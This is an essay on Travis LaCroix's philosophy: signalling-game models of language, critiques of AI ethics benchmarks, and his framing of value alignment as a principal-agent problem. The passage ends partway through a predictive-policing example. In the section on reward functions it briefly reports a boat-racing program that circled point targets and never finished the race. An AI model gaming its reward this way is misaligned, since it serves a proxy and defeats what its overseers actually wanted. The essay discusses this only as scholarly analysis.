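# Travis LaCroix on value alignment as a principal-agent problem

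## Background and the early work on signals and language, from 2019

Travis LaCroix is a philosopher at Durham University who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and the evolution of language. He received his doctorate in logic and philosophy of science from the University of California, Irvine, in 2020. He did part of his doctoral work at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave him space and funding. He taught at Dalhousie University in Canada before moving to Durham. His main thesis about AI is that alignment is a principal-agent problem. A person (the principal) hands a task to a system (the agent), and things can go wrong when the system's objective differs from what the person wants, or when one has information the other lacks.

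The value alignment problem is usually defined as the problem of ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divided it into a technical part (how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to build in). The technical part is hard because training adjusts a system to maximise or minimise one mathematical quantity, its objective function, and few of the things people care about are quantities. Engineers therefore use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For example, a video service that wants satisfied viewers may train its recommender on minutes watched, which can rise even when viewers become less satisfied.

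Before working on value alignment, LaCroix studied how signals come to have meaning. He connects the two problems in his later work, where he argues that alignment requires language.

### How two players come to share a code

The philosopher David Lewis devised the signalling game in 1969 to explain how signals can have conventional meanings without a prior language in which to agree on them. The smallest version has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. A sender sees the state and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one right act. If the receiver picks it, both players get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get nothing. At the start, neither signal has any connection with either state. Two codes work perfectly, differing only in which signal stands for which state, and nothing in the game favours either.

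Brian Skyrms, who later sat on LaCroix's doctoral committee, recast the game in evolutionary terms. He asked whether players who have no foresight and don't know they are in a game would end up with one of the two codes. In his dissertation, *Complex Signals*, LaCroix (2020) explains the simplest learning rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each act. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. Both put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. A first success raises the chance of repeating that choice from one half to two thirds.

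That is enough to produce a code. In simulations, the players succeed in about 80 per cent of rounds after 100 plays and about 90 per cent after 300. Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that in this smallest game, with both states equally likely, the success rate converges to 100 per cent and the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge.

The guarantee does not extend to bigger games. The dissertation reports simulations by LaCroix's supervisor, Jeffrey Barrett, in which a run counted as a failure if the players were succeeding less than 80 per cent of the time after a million plays. With three states, signals and acts, 9.6 per cent of runs failed; with four, 21.9 per cent; with eight, 59.4 per cent. The players in those runs did better than chance, but they had usually got stuck using one signal for several states.

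### Is compositionality the right target?

Even a perfect code of this kind is only a list of signals, each with its own meaning. Human language is compositional. The meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, so a speaker can understand a sentence they have never heard before. Many researchers have treated compositionality as the thing to explain about the origin of language, including many in emergent communication, a branch of machine learning in which untrained neural networks must invent a code to succeed at a joint task.

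In *Biology and Compositionality*, a workshop paper addressed to that branch, LaCroix (2019) argued from primate evolution that both groups had picked the wrong target. In 2019, nearly all the data suggesting compositional calls in animals came from a few species of African forest monkey. The putty-nosed monkey, for example, has one call for eagles and another for leopards, and the two in sequence prompt the group to move somewhere else. LaCroix reported nothing similar in any other monkey or in any great ape. The last common ancestor of those monkeys and humans lived about 25 million years ago. If it already had some rudiment of compositional signalling, then almost every line descended from it lost the rudiment, the few monkeys that kept it did not develop it further for more than 20 million years, and the human line developed it into full language within about two million. LaCroix finds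 this possible but implausible, and concludes that human syntax probably had no compositional precursor. So if language evolved gradually, compositionality is not what researchers should try to evolve step by step.

The argument applies only if language evolved gradually. Some linguists, including Noam Chomsky, hold that it appeared suddenly, and LaCroix says in the dissertation that he assumes the gradual view and does not defend it. The argument also needs a premise, explicit in the dissertation, that a system of communication is either compositional or not, with no degrees in between. Someone who accepts degrees of compositionality can agree with all the claims about the monkeys and still look for a gradual path within the human line. The whole case also relies on an absence of evidence, which further field work on apes could change.

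The inference from biology to engineering is even weaker. LaCroix pointed to a 2018 result by Bahdanau and colleagues, in which a network trained on the commands "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice" failed on "jump twice". He suggested that such failures might come from aiming at compositionality. But a network can also fail to generalise because of its architecture or training data, and engineers need not follow the route that evolution took. LaCroix's claim is conditional here too, since it applies only if machine learning is to be guided by biology.

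Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) reviewed about ten years of this research in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* and found that compositionality was still a central aim, with fairly settled ways of measuring and encouraging it. They judge it clearly necessary that the networks have fewer symbols than meanings, so that they cannot give each meaning its own symbol. Regularising the receiving network, or resetting it from time to time, also helps, perhaps because the sender then has to produce a code that a new receiver can learn quickly. They note that these results come from small models in simple environments, but the results still count against the stronger reading of LaCroix's paper, that programmes aimed at compositionality should not be expected to work. Large language models do not settle the question, because they learn from human text, which is already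 compositional.

### Reflexivity

LaCroix proposes reflexivity in place of compositionality. In ordinary language, reflexivity is the ability to talk about language, but in the models it has a more modest meaning: players who have learned a signal can use it to shape how they communicate later. Unlike most other learned habits, a signalling convention can therefore help players acquire more signalling conventions. LaCroix describes a feedback loop in which simple codes help to build complex ones, and he treats complex syntax as a by-product.

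The dissertation's "correction game" is the clearest example. The players already share a signal for yes and no, learned earlier, and they use it while they work out a code for a new situation. Another of the dissertation's models also appeared in a journal article, *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic*, in which LaCroix (2019) found that players can acquire logical operations more efficiently by combining ones they have than by learning each from scratch. For example, a player who has mastered "not both", which is true unless both inputs are true, can get "or" by learning only to flip each input before applying the old operation.

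Reflexivity also plays a role in a model from *On the Evolution of Compositional Language* (Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms, 2020). Two basic senders and a basic receiver play an ordinary signalling game, in which one sender might come to signal an animal's colour and the other its species. At a level above them, an executive sender learns which of the basic senders should signal in a given context, and an executive receiver learns how the basic receiver should interpret the signals. Compositional signalling does evolve in this model. LaCroix attributes this to the executives, because their choices refer to parts of the game below them and the same basic game without executives yields nothing compositional. His reading fits the model well but leaves open where executives come from, since the modellers put them there. Barrett and Skyrms have separately studied how simple games might assemble themselves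 into layered ones.

### Whole strings and their parts

In a manuscript from the same period, *Accounting for Polysemy and Role Asymmetry in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, LaCroix argued that the basic game falls short, objecting that earlier models ignored the difference between the sender's role and the receiver's. LaCroix (2025) expressed this objection as a calculation in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*. A preprint of the argument had circulated since 2022.

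The calculation uses Skyrms's measure of the information a signal carries about a state. It divides the probability of the state given the signal by the probability of the state beforehand, then takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives a result in bits. A signal that doubles the probability of a state carries one bit about that state, and a signal that leaves the probability unchanged carries none.

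Suppose something is hidden in one of the four quarters of a field, each equally likely. The sender's signal has two parts, "north" or "south" and "east" or "west". "North" alone raises the probability of the north-east quarter from 1/4 to 1/2, which is one bit of information. "North east" raises it to 1, which is two bits, the most a signal can give about the location. From the sender's side the code is compositional, since each part gives separate information and the two together identify the quarter.

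The receiver in the standard model has four urns, one for each complete string. Suppose the sender replaces "east" with a new sound, always used in the same circumstances. The receiver has no learned response to "north" plus the new sound, so the model adds a new urn with one ball for each act. Every act then has a probability of 1/4, the same as with no signal, so the string carries zero bits about the act. But "north" still has its old meaning, and anyone who understood it would search the northern half and have one bit.

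| String sent | Before the change | After: receiver who learned whole strings | After: receiver who learned the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| north + east (later the new sound) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| north + west | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| south + east (later the new sound) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| south + west | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Average | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

LaCroix concludes that the receiver had been treating each string as a single signal. Combining signals in a fixed pattern, which is all that syntax amounts to in these models, therefore does not produce compositional meaning. Skyrms had written that the information in a complex signal is a function of the information in its parts, but on LaCroix's analysis this is true only for the sender. Because the calculation looks only at the players' behaviour after they have settled on a code, he holds that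 it does not matter how they learned. On this view, changing the learning rule without changing the game will fail for the same reason, and explaining compositionality requires a different game.

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, disputes that last step in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025). He agrees that receivers in the conventional models learn nothing compositional, but denies that syntax is the cause. A receiver with urns only for whole strings could not have learned about the parts, whatever the sender did. He therefore keeps the senders, signals and payoffs, and changes what the receiver stores.

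Freeborn's "minimalist" receiver has one urn for each part of a signal. In the field example, these would be urns for north, south, east and west, and a success with "north east" adds a ball to both the north urn and the east urn. The north urn fills with balls for the two northern quarters, and the east urn with balls for the two eastern ones. If the receiver pools the two urns and draws at random, it goes to the north-east quarter only 50% of the time, and to each of two wrong quarters 25% of the time. Freeborn adds a function that exaggerates the lead of the best-supported act, a standard device in neural networks, and the players then reach a working code. When he replaced a signal at turn 50,000 of a simulation, the conventional receiver lost almost one bit on average and the minimalist almost half a bit. The table lists a loss of half a bit for a receiver who understands the parts.

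The "generalist" receiver keeps records of both parts and whole strings, and arrives at a code as often as the conventional one does. Whether it passes LaCroix's test depends on how it treats a new sound. If it learns every combination containing the sound from scratch, it loses almost a full bit, just like the conventional receiver. If it assumes that the new sound is statistically independent of what it already knows about the other part, it loses only half. Freeborn presents this as flexibility, but it is also something of a concession, because the modeller chooses the assumption that preserves the meaning of "north".

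Freeborn responds to the objection that he built the answer into his receivers by saying that they are simply more general learners, which could also learn other logical relations, such as "either but not both". This is true of the generalist, but the minimalist only adds up the support from each part of the message. No such sum can represent "either but not both", a limitation of single-layer networks known since the 1960s. Freeborn also accepts that both receivers ultimately act on the whole message, but he thinks what matters is how they arrive at the action.

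Freeborn seems to be right on the main point. Before any signal changes, a receiver who has learned the parts and one who has learned only whole strings can behave identically. They behave differently when a new string arrives, because each receiver's response depends on what it has stored and how it generalises. LaCroix's result of zero bits comes from the fresh urn, which is part of the learning model. His calculation is correct for the receivers he analysed, but it cannot show that every way of learning in the same game must fail. Calling Freeborn's receivers a new "architecture" would keep LaCroix's claim technically true but make it much less interesting.

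Neither side gets very far towards human language. In the field example, the parts combine only by overlap, so "north" and "east" together mean north-east. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld calls this trivial compositionality, and he proved that nothing richer can arise if the set of states is fixed, success means identifying the true state, and all messages have the same length. His model drops the fixed set of states and uses larger neural networks. In it, one signal picks out a property such as size and another indicates whether to look for the most or the least of it, so the second modifies the first. People have little trouble with composition. Freeborn cites experiments in which participants given an invented code soon used its parts to interpret combinations they had never seen.

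### When sender and receiver want different things

In all these games the players win or lose together. While at Mila, LaCroix also worked with Michael Noukhovitch, Angeliki Lazaridou and Aaron Courville on games in which players do not all win or lose together. They wrote that modern machine learning at the time had only negative results on whether competing programs could learn to communicate by standard reinforcement learning.

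Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a game in which the conflict of interest can be varied gradually. The sender has a target somewhere on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle further round. The sender sends a signal, the receiver picks a point on the circle, and each player's loss is the distance in degrees between that point and their own target. At an angle of zero the players want the same thing, while at 180 degrees any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. A receiver who gets nothing from the signal will land, on average, 90 degrees from either target, so a player benefits from communication only if their average loss is below 90.

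That baseline also gives a way to tell communication from manipulation. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, had shown that a program's messages can carry information about what it will do next and still have no effect on any receiver. When players compete, a signal may also affect the receiver but benefit only the sender. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore looked at whether both players did better than they would have without the signal.

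They found that communication emerged in proportion to how far the players' interests coincided, and that it broke down at around 120 degrees. An appendix qualifies that figure. At 120 degrees, a point halfway between the targets would leave each player only 60 degrees off, well under 90. Both could still gain from a shared code, so a breakdown there means that the learning algorithms failed to find one. They also returned to a bargaining game in which Cao and colleagues had reported in 2018 that self-interested programs failed to learn to communicate. They found that communication emerged in that game only if both sides stood to benefit, and that a small change to the rules was enough to produce it.

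Later results have superseded the negative ones that prompted this work. Later in 2021, *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* reported that communication emerged among self-interested learners who could choose whether to use it, in games where each player has several objectives. Their behavior depended on the game and on what they were allowed to tell each other, and under some rules they cycled through strategies without settling. Research on compositional codes has still mostly studied senders and receivers with common interests. In the survey by Bailey and colleagues, by far the most common task is Lewis's game, where the sender gains nothing by misleading the receiver.

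## The case against trolley problems and ethics benchmarks, from 2022

LaCroix's case against ethics benchmarks began with the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere released in June 2016. Players see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose who should die. A session has 13 scenarios, each with two possible outcomes. The scenarios vary nine factors: the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness, and social status; whether they are passengers or pedestrians; whether they are crossing legally; and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Players cannot choose to slow down and stop, because the experimenters wanted to force hard choices. By the time they published their results in *Nature* in 2018, they had collected nearly 40 million decisions. Players worldwide tended to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller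 ones, and the young over the old.

Three of the experimenters also helped to write *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which proposed using the players' answers to guide machines. Philosophers have never agreed on a set of ethical principles that a programmer could write down, so the paper suggested using votes instead. From about 18 million decisions that 1.3 million players made in the game, Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to each feature of a crash, such as the number of girls or doctors killed, and then averaged the weights over all players. A car facing an unavoidable crash would use these averages to score each option and choose the one with the best score.

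With two options, this shortcut picked the same winner as a vote among the players' individual models in 98.2 per cent of test cases. That figure measures agreement with the votes, which are the system's only standard. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote as a last resort, for cases where the car has no safe option and the law does not settle the matter. They also conceded that people might object to counting gender or profession at all. LaCroix dates the proposal to a month after the *Nature* paper, but a first version had appeared in 2017, so the idea of automating decisions came before that paper.

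### What a dilemma is for

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix objected that such projects misuse the trolley problem. Philippa Foot introduced it in a 1967 article on abortion. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In a later variation, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that is wrong, although the numbers are the same. The puzzle is to explain why the two judgments differ. Foot's explanation, as LaCroix summarizes it, was that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. Trolleys were useful to her because readers have fewer settled convictions about them than about abortion.

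On this account, the conclusion of the thought experiment is conditional: if your intuitions are roughly these, then this principle explains them. It does not establish that anyone should divert a trolley. If two people's intuitions differ, neither person is mistaken, and philosophers have more to explain. LaCroix concludes that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and it needs right answers. In image recognition, for example, the dataset holds labelled photographs and the metric counts how often a model's label matches. Some researchers, among them Bjørgen and colleagues in 2018, had proposed scoring machines on moral dilemmas in the same way. LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because it treats a tool for probing intuitions as if it came with an answer key. In practice, survey data stand in for the right answers. In *A Category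 Mistake*, a post on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), LaCroix explains that researchers want to know which choice is ethically correct but instead ask which choice the majority prefers, and that their data show only what most of the people who happened to respond say they prefer.

Suppose a survey asks whether a car should hit two jaywalkers or one person crossing on green, and 60 per cent of respondents would spare the two. A model that always spares the two matches the majority and scores 100 per cent. In a country with more respect for traffic law, 60 per cent might spare the one instead, and the same model would score zero. In the real data, most countries agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength, so such reversals are most likely where two preferences conflict, as sparing more people and sparing the law-abiding do here.

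LaCroix claims that dilemmas have no right answer, but his argument doesn't require this. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, think the trolley case has a right answer. LaCroix softens the claim himself, saying that dilemmas are inherently difficult, and concedes in a footnote that they could validate machines if someone had established which moral theory was correct. The defensible claim is that nobody has established the answers and that a survey majority cannot supply them. Even this claim covers only dilemmas, so the 2022 argument does not apply to a benchmark built from easy questions, such as whether a nurse may steal from patients.

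### If acceptability is all there is

Moral realism is the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. An anti-realist can object that there are no such facts, so social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone could measure, and the Moral Machine's data are the right data to use. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers usually present their results as measurements of ethics. Over time, he warns, people come to treat social acceptability as ethics itself. A carmaker could then advertise a car as ethical just because its decisions match survey responses.

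This reply turns the charge into one about labelling, a charge that applies to some targets better than others. Noothigattu and colleagues said openly that they had no ground truth and were aggregating opinion. LaCroix needs his other objection against them, that what people say they want does not determine what a car ought to do. They could answer by adding a premise about legitimacy, that the public's view should decide when experts disagree and someone has to choose. This premise is a contestable moral claim, but adding it removes the logical error.

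The experimenters, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, defended the survey on narrower grounds in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020). They agreed that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle the trade-offs, but argued that experts still need to know what the public thinks, if only to prepare for the reaction when they overrule it. Germany's ethics commission, for instance, prohibited any discrimination by age, while the game's players largely favoured sparing children over the elderly. The experimenters kept the scenarios simple to isolate general preferences, and wrote that the responses alone were not sufficient to inform the programming of cars.

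Awad and colleagues also denied that trolley cases are too rare to matter. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 cyclists. Two new programs would each cut the deaths to 20. Under one, 15 passengers and five cyclists die; under the other, one passenger and 19 cyclists. No single crash has to look like a trolley problem, but someone still has to choose a program. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the experimenters, made the same point about a car's position in its lane, which shifts risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians. This is a good defence of studying trade-offs and asking the public about them, but it does not justify using the public's answers to score how ethical a machine is.

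### The impossibility argument

LaCroix calls his conclusion about dilemmas more modest than the one he reached with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, which circulated as a draft in 2022 and came out in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark of ethics is possible, with or without dilemmas. One half of their argument covers the case where moral realism is true, and the other covers the case where it is false.

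Under two rivals to moral realism, emotivism and error theory, a model's answers have no moral truth to match. According to emotivism, "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. According to error theory, all such claims are false because there are no objective moral values to make them true. If realism is true, there are right answers, but the possible situations are endless and no dataset includes all the rare ones. A model may do well on every item and still go wrong in a situation that nobody thought to include.

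The first half proves less than it seems to, because some of realism's rivals leave room for correct answers. If morality depends on social conventions, as some philosophers hold, researchers could test a model against those conventions. LaCroix and Luccioni write that each rival theory brings "a distinct standard for benchmarking". They object that none of these is the objective standard that researchers seem to have in mind. That means the researchers have misdescribed their tests, which is a less serious mistake than attempting the impossible.

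They also consider the objection that one can train a vision system to recognise unicorns, although there are none. They answer that the pictures are real and that people agree on what counts as a unicorn, whereas there can be no accurate data on morality without moral facts. But the unicorn data are accurate because people agree, and people agree on many moral questions too, such as whether it is wrong to torture animals for fun. A benchmark built from those questions would measure conformity to shared judgement, which some anti-realists would say is all that "ethical" can mean.

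Taken at face value, the argument from rare cases would rule out nearly every benchmark. No set of photographs covers every street scene, for example. If a situation comes up once in 100,000 decisions, a random test of 1,000 items has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, while a system that makes ten million decisions will encounter it about 100 times. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will behave well everywhere. Benchmark scores can still show that one system makes fewer mistakes than another in common situations, which is mostly what people use them for. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the stakes differ, since a chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose a game. High stakes are a good reason to require more than a benchmark score before deployment. But the stakes are just as high for a system that reads X-rays, and testers can still measure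 its accuracy.

Many other benchmarks share the weaknesses of ethics benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only about half of the papers discussed the validity of their benchmark, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. The review includes recommendations and a checklist for building better benchmarks.

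### Values in place of ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni propose asking how closely a system is aligned with some set of values instead of how ethical it is. Philosophers dispute whether ethics is objective, but LaCroix and Luccioni write that values are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who invokes them has to say which values and whose. AI research has its own unstated values. They cite a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, in which Birhane and colleagues found that 87 per cent valued performance and 79 per cent had authors with ties to corporations. It matters whose values count in carmaking, for example, because buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, even when the ethical choice would be to sacrifice them.

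The objection about moral facts doesn't apply to a test against openly stated values. Suppose a hospital requires that its AI assistant never disclose a diagnosis to a patient's employer. Testers can send a thousand requests from fictional employers and count the disclosures, and the count means the same whether or not moral realism is true. Someone may still word a request in a way no tester imagined, so the score guarantees nothing about rare cases. Broad values are harder to test. If the hospital asks for "respect for privacy", someone has to decide whether the assistant may tell a worried daughter, and such rulings become a new answer key that others can dispute. A system can also match a stated set of values perfectly when those values are vile, so talking about values instead of ethics leaves out part of what people usually want to know when they ask whether a system is ethical.

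### Two evaluations of language models

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests language models on prompts sorted by moral theory, with crowdworkers' labels as the answer key. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, audited it in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) by relabelling 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of three categories. In the utilitarianism category, where a model judges which of two scenarios is more pleasant, their labels differed from the crowdworkers' on 19 per cent of pairs. In the category for deontology, the family of theories centred on duties, 18 per cent of prompts did not test ethical reasoning, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible. They also judged that 17 per cent of the utilitarianism prompts and 8 per cent of the deontology prompts needed more context.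 They connected this with LaCroix and Luccioni's view that such benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values and contexts.

With a sample of 100, the figure of 19 per cent has a wide margin of error (roughly 12 to 28 per cent), and a disagreement about which scenario is more pleasant does not show who was right. These are still serious faults in what Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin call probably the most-cited dataset of its kind. But better prompts and labels could fix many of them, and calling a label poor assumes that a better one exists. The audit supports LaCroix's complaint that researchers mistake what they are measuring, but gives little support to the claim that ethics cannot be measured.

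Later tests moved away from verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticised earlier tests for relying on verdicts and on scenarios with the morally relevant features already pointed out. *MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning and has no answer key for its conclusions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of its 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might be that the model notices a particular person's interests, and each criterion carries a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second language model then uses the criteria to grade the reasoning that the first one writes before its answer, or a summary of that reasoning. Where this judge did worst, its F1 score, a measure of agreement with human graders, was 76 out of 100.

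The designers also checked whether the criteria favoured one conclusion. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one choice and another group did so for the opposite choice. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. A test of 30 scenarios could miss a small bias, but the result directly answers LaCroix's 2022 objection. A benchmark can use a dilemma that has no right answer, provided that some ways of thinking about it are better than others.

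That proviso matters because 83 per cent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A high score therefore means reasoning that satisfies a mostly English-speaking group of philosophers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a related objection to Kilov and colleagues' test, which relies on human judgements of what good moral reasoning is. The paper argues that such a standard does not carry over to settings where people hold different values, and proposes testing structural conditions of moral competence before choosing any values to align with.

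*MoReBench* also has an ordinary proxy problem. The largest model did not score highest in any of five model families, possibly because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five. The models, all from 2025, satisfied around 80 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other. Results also depend on how testers elicit the reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones reason well under better conditions.

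A companion set of 150 scenarios comes closest to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend. Experts wrote the criteria for each scenario strictly from within one of five named theories, and the models had to reason by that theory. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 56.7 per cent on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements among self-interested parties. It makes sense to ask whether reasoning is good Kantian reasoning even if Kant was wrong or there are no moral facts. Kantians will disagree about some answers, but it is clear which standard they are trying to apply.

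### Measuring degrees of alignment

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) extends the argument from ethics to alignment in general. To measure how far a system falls short of an objective, one must first state the objective formally. Nobody can do that for complex social goals, which is why engineers use proxies. If they had a reliable measure of the gap between proxy and goal, they could use it to design a better proxy. LaCroix concludes that, for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle. He allows that it may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks.

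This overlooks measures that are good enough for checking a proxy but too slow or expensive to train on. The video service that trains on minutes watched can also interview 500 viewers a month about whether they were glad they watched. If the two measures diverge, the company has found misalignment and can adjust the proxy, then repeat the process. Improving step by step in this way is not circular. The interviews are a proxy too, since people misremember and like to please interviewers, so LaCroix is right that the company never learns its exact distance from the goal. But it can learn that this month's recommender is probably worse than last month's, which is enough for many decisions.

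Because he thinks measurement fails here, LaCroix holds that decisions about deployment must depend on inductive risk, an idea he takes from philosophers of science such as Heather Douglas. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who acts on one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An error rate of 2 per cent may be acceptable in a tool that suggests recipes and intolerable in one that sets drug doses. Weighing the harms of error helps people decide how much evidence to demand, but they still need evidence to estimate the error rate.

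Read literally, the 2026 claim undercuts the 2025 proposal, since most of the values people care about are complex. LaCroix and Luccioni could reply that, as they wrote, considering values does not entail a standard for benchmarking. But without a standard, no outsider can check a company's statement that its product is largely aligned with its values, and the company can advertise that as freely as it could have advertised an ethical car. The exemption for simple tasks reconciles the claim and the proposal better. When someone has stated a value narrowly, as in the hospital's rule about diagnoses, testers can measure how often a system complies. For values such as fairness, they can find failures and compare versions, but any overall degree of alignment remains a judgement, and whoever makes it should say which errors they would accept and who would suffer from them.

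## Alignment as a principal-agent problem, 2022 to 2025

LaCroix bases his account of alignment problems on the economics of delegation. He set it out in a July 2022 draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, and later built a textbook around it. When shareholders hire a chief executive, or a car owner hires a mechanic, the principal usually knows less than the agent about the work. Economists distinguish three forms of this informational asymmetry. In adverse selection, the principal cannot judge the agent before the deal. For example, a job applicant knows how skilled they are, but the hiring committee does not. In moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does after the deal, as when an insured driver takes risks the insurer never learns about. In non-verifiability, both sides know what happened, but no third party can establish it.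 An author and a publisher may both know that a manuscript is poor, for example, but be unable to prove it to a court.

LaCroix takes from this literature the result that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. They are not sufficient because a principal who faces no hidden information can write a contract that fully controls the agent, as Laffont and Martimort (2001) showed in *The Theory of Incentives I*. Suppose a homeowner wants four hours of weeding, and her gardener would rather sit in the shade. If she can watch him, she can offer £80 for four hours and nothing for less, and he will do the weeding despite their conflicting goals. If she is away all day, she sees only the garden, and can't tell whether any weeds are there because he was lazy or because the week was wet.

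LaCroix uses a guessing game to show that conflict is not necessary either. A principal picks a number, an agent has to guess it, and both receive a payoff if the guess is right. Although they want the same thing, the agent will usually fail.

The two examples involve different kinds of ignorance. The homeowner lacks information that the gardener has, and this hurts her only because he would rather not weed. In the guessing game, which LaCroix himself presents as a coordination game, the agent lacks information that the principal has, and one message solves the problem.

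LaCroix goes further in the published version of the argument, *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024), and calls informational asymmetries "necessary and sufficient" for such problems. This claim is too strong, because principals can sometimes work around hidden information even when goals conflict. For example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) how an owner who does not know what a project will cost the agent can sell the agent the whole project for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps the returns, so it has an incentive to choose the most productive course. This works only if the agent can afford the price and does not mind the risk.

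### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, had already applied this economics to AI. A contract sets a human agent's rewards for different actions, and a reward function does the same for a machine, but neither covers everything. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has no provision for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

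People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot think of every contingency, drafting is costly, courts cannot check some things, and they expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each reason has a counterpart in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Standard economic models help least with contingencies nobody thought of, since most assume that the principal already knows every action open to the agent.

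LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, extended the comparison to companies. Companies and learning systems both maximise something within limits. In linear problems, a best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, against the limits. A company that maximises profit will likewise go as far as the law allows, so a small drafting mistake can allow serious harm. They suggested that regulators should rely more on broad principles, which people have to interpret, and less on precise rules. They called the relation between the two fields an analogy, but by 2022 LaCroix was calling it an identity of formal structure. His argument about language depends on that stronger claim.

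### The structural definition

LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, defines the value alignment problem by the situation that produces it, in which a human principal delegates a task to an artificial agent. The problem can arise if either the agent's objective function does not match what the principal really wants or the principal and the agent have unequal information.

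LaCroix prefers this definition to the standard wording because "human values" leaves unclear which humans and which values are meant. His definition concerns the conditions under which misalignment arises, and it applies to systems already in use. A biased hiring program and an opaque credit score both count as alignment problems, whereas much of the older literature concentrated on hypothetical superintelligent machines. The definition also helps people find the source of a problem. LaCroix places both of Gabriel's parts, the technical and the normative, on the objectives axis, and argues that Gabriel's division leaves out failures of information and conflicts over whose objectives count.

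But the definition gives only conditions under which a problem *can* arise. Pocket calculators meet the second condition, since almost nobody who uses one knows how it works, yet they pose no alignment problem. The philosopher Rune Nyrup, who reviewed the book in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2026), notes that it does not directly define misalignment. LaCroix's first condition even uses the word "misaligned". To decide whether a system is misaligned, we still have to compare what it does with what somebody wants, much as the standard wording implied.

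### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Nyrup fully accepts the objectives axis, and LaCroix's main example, predictive policing, shows why it is useful. A police department wants to reduce crime by sending patrols where crime happens. Since nobody can observe all crime, the software learns from past arrests, which depend partly on where the police have patrolled.

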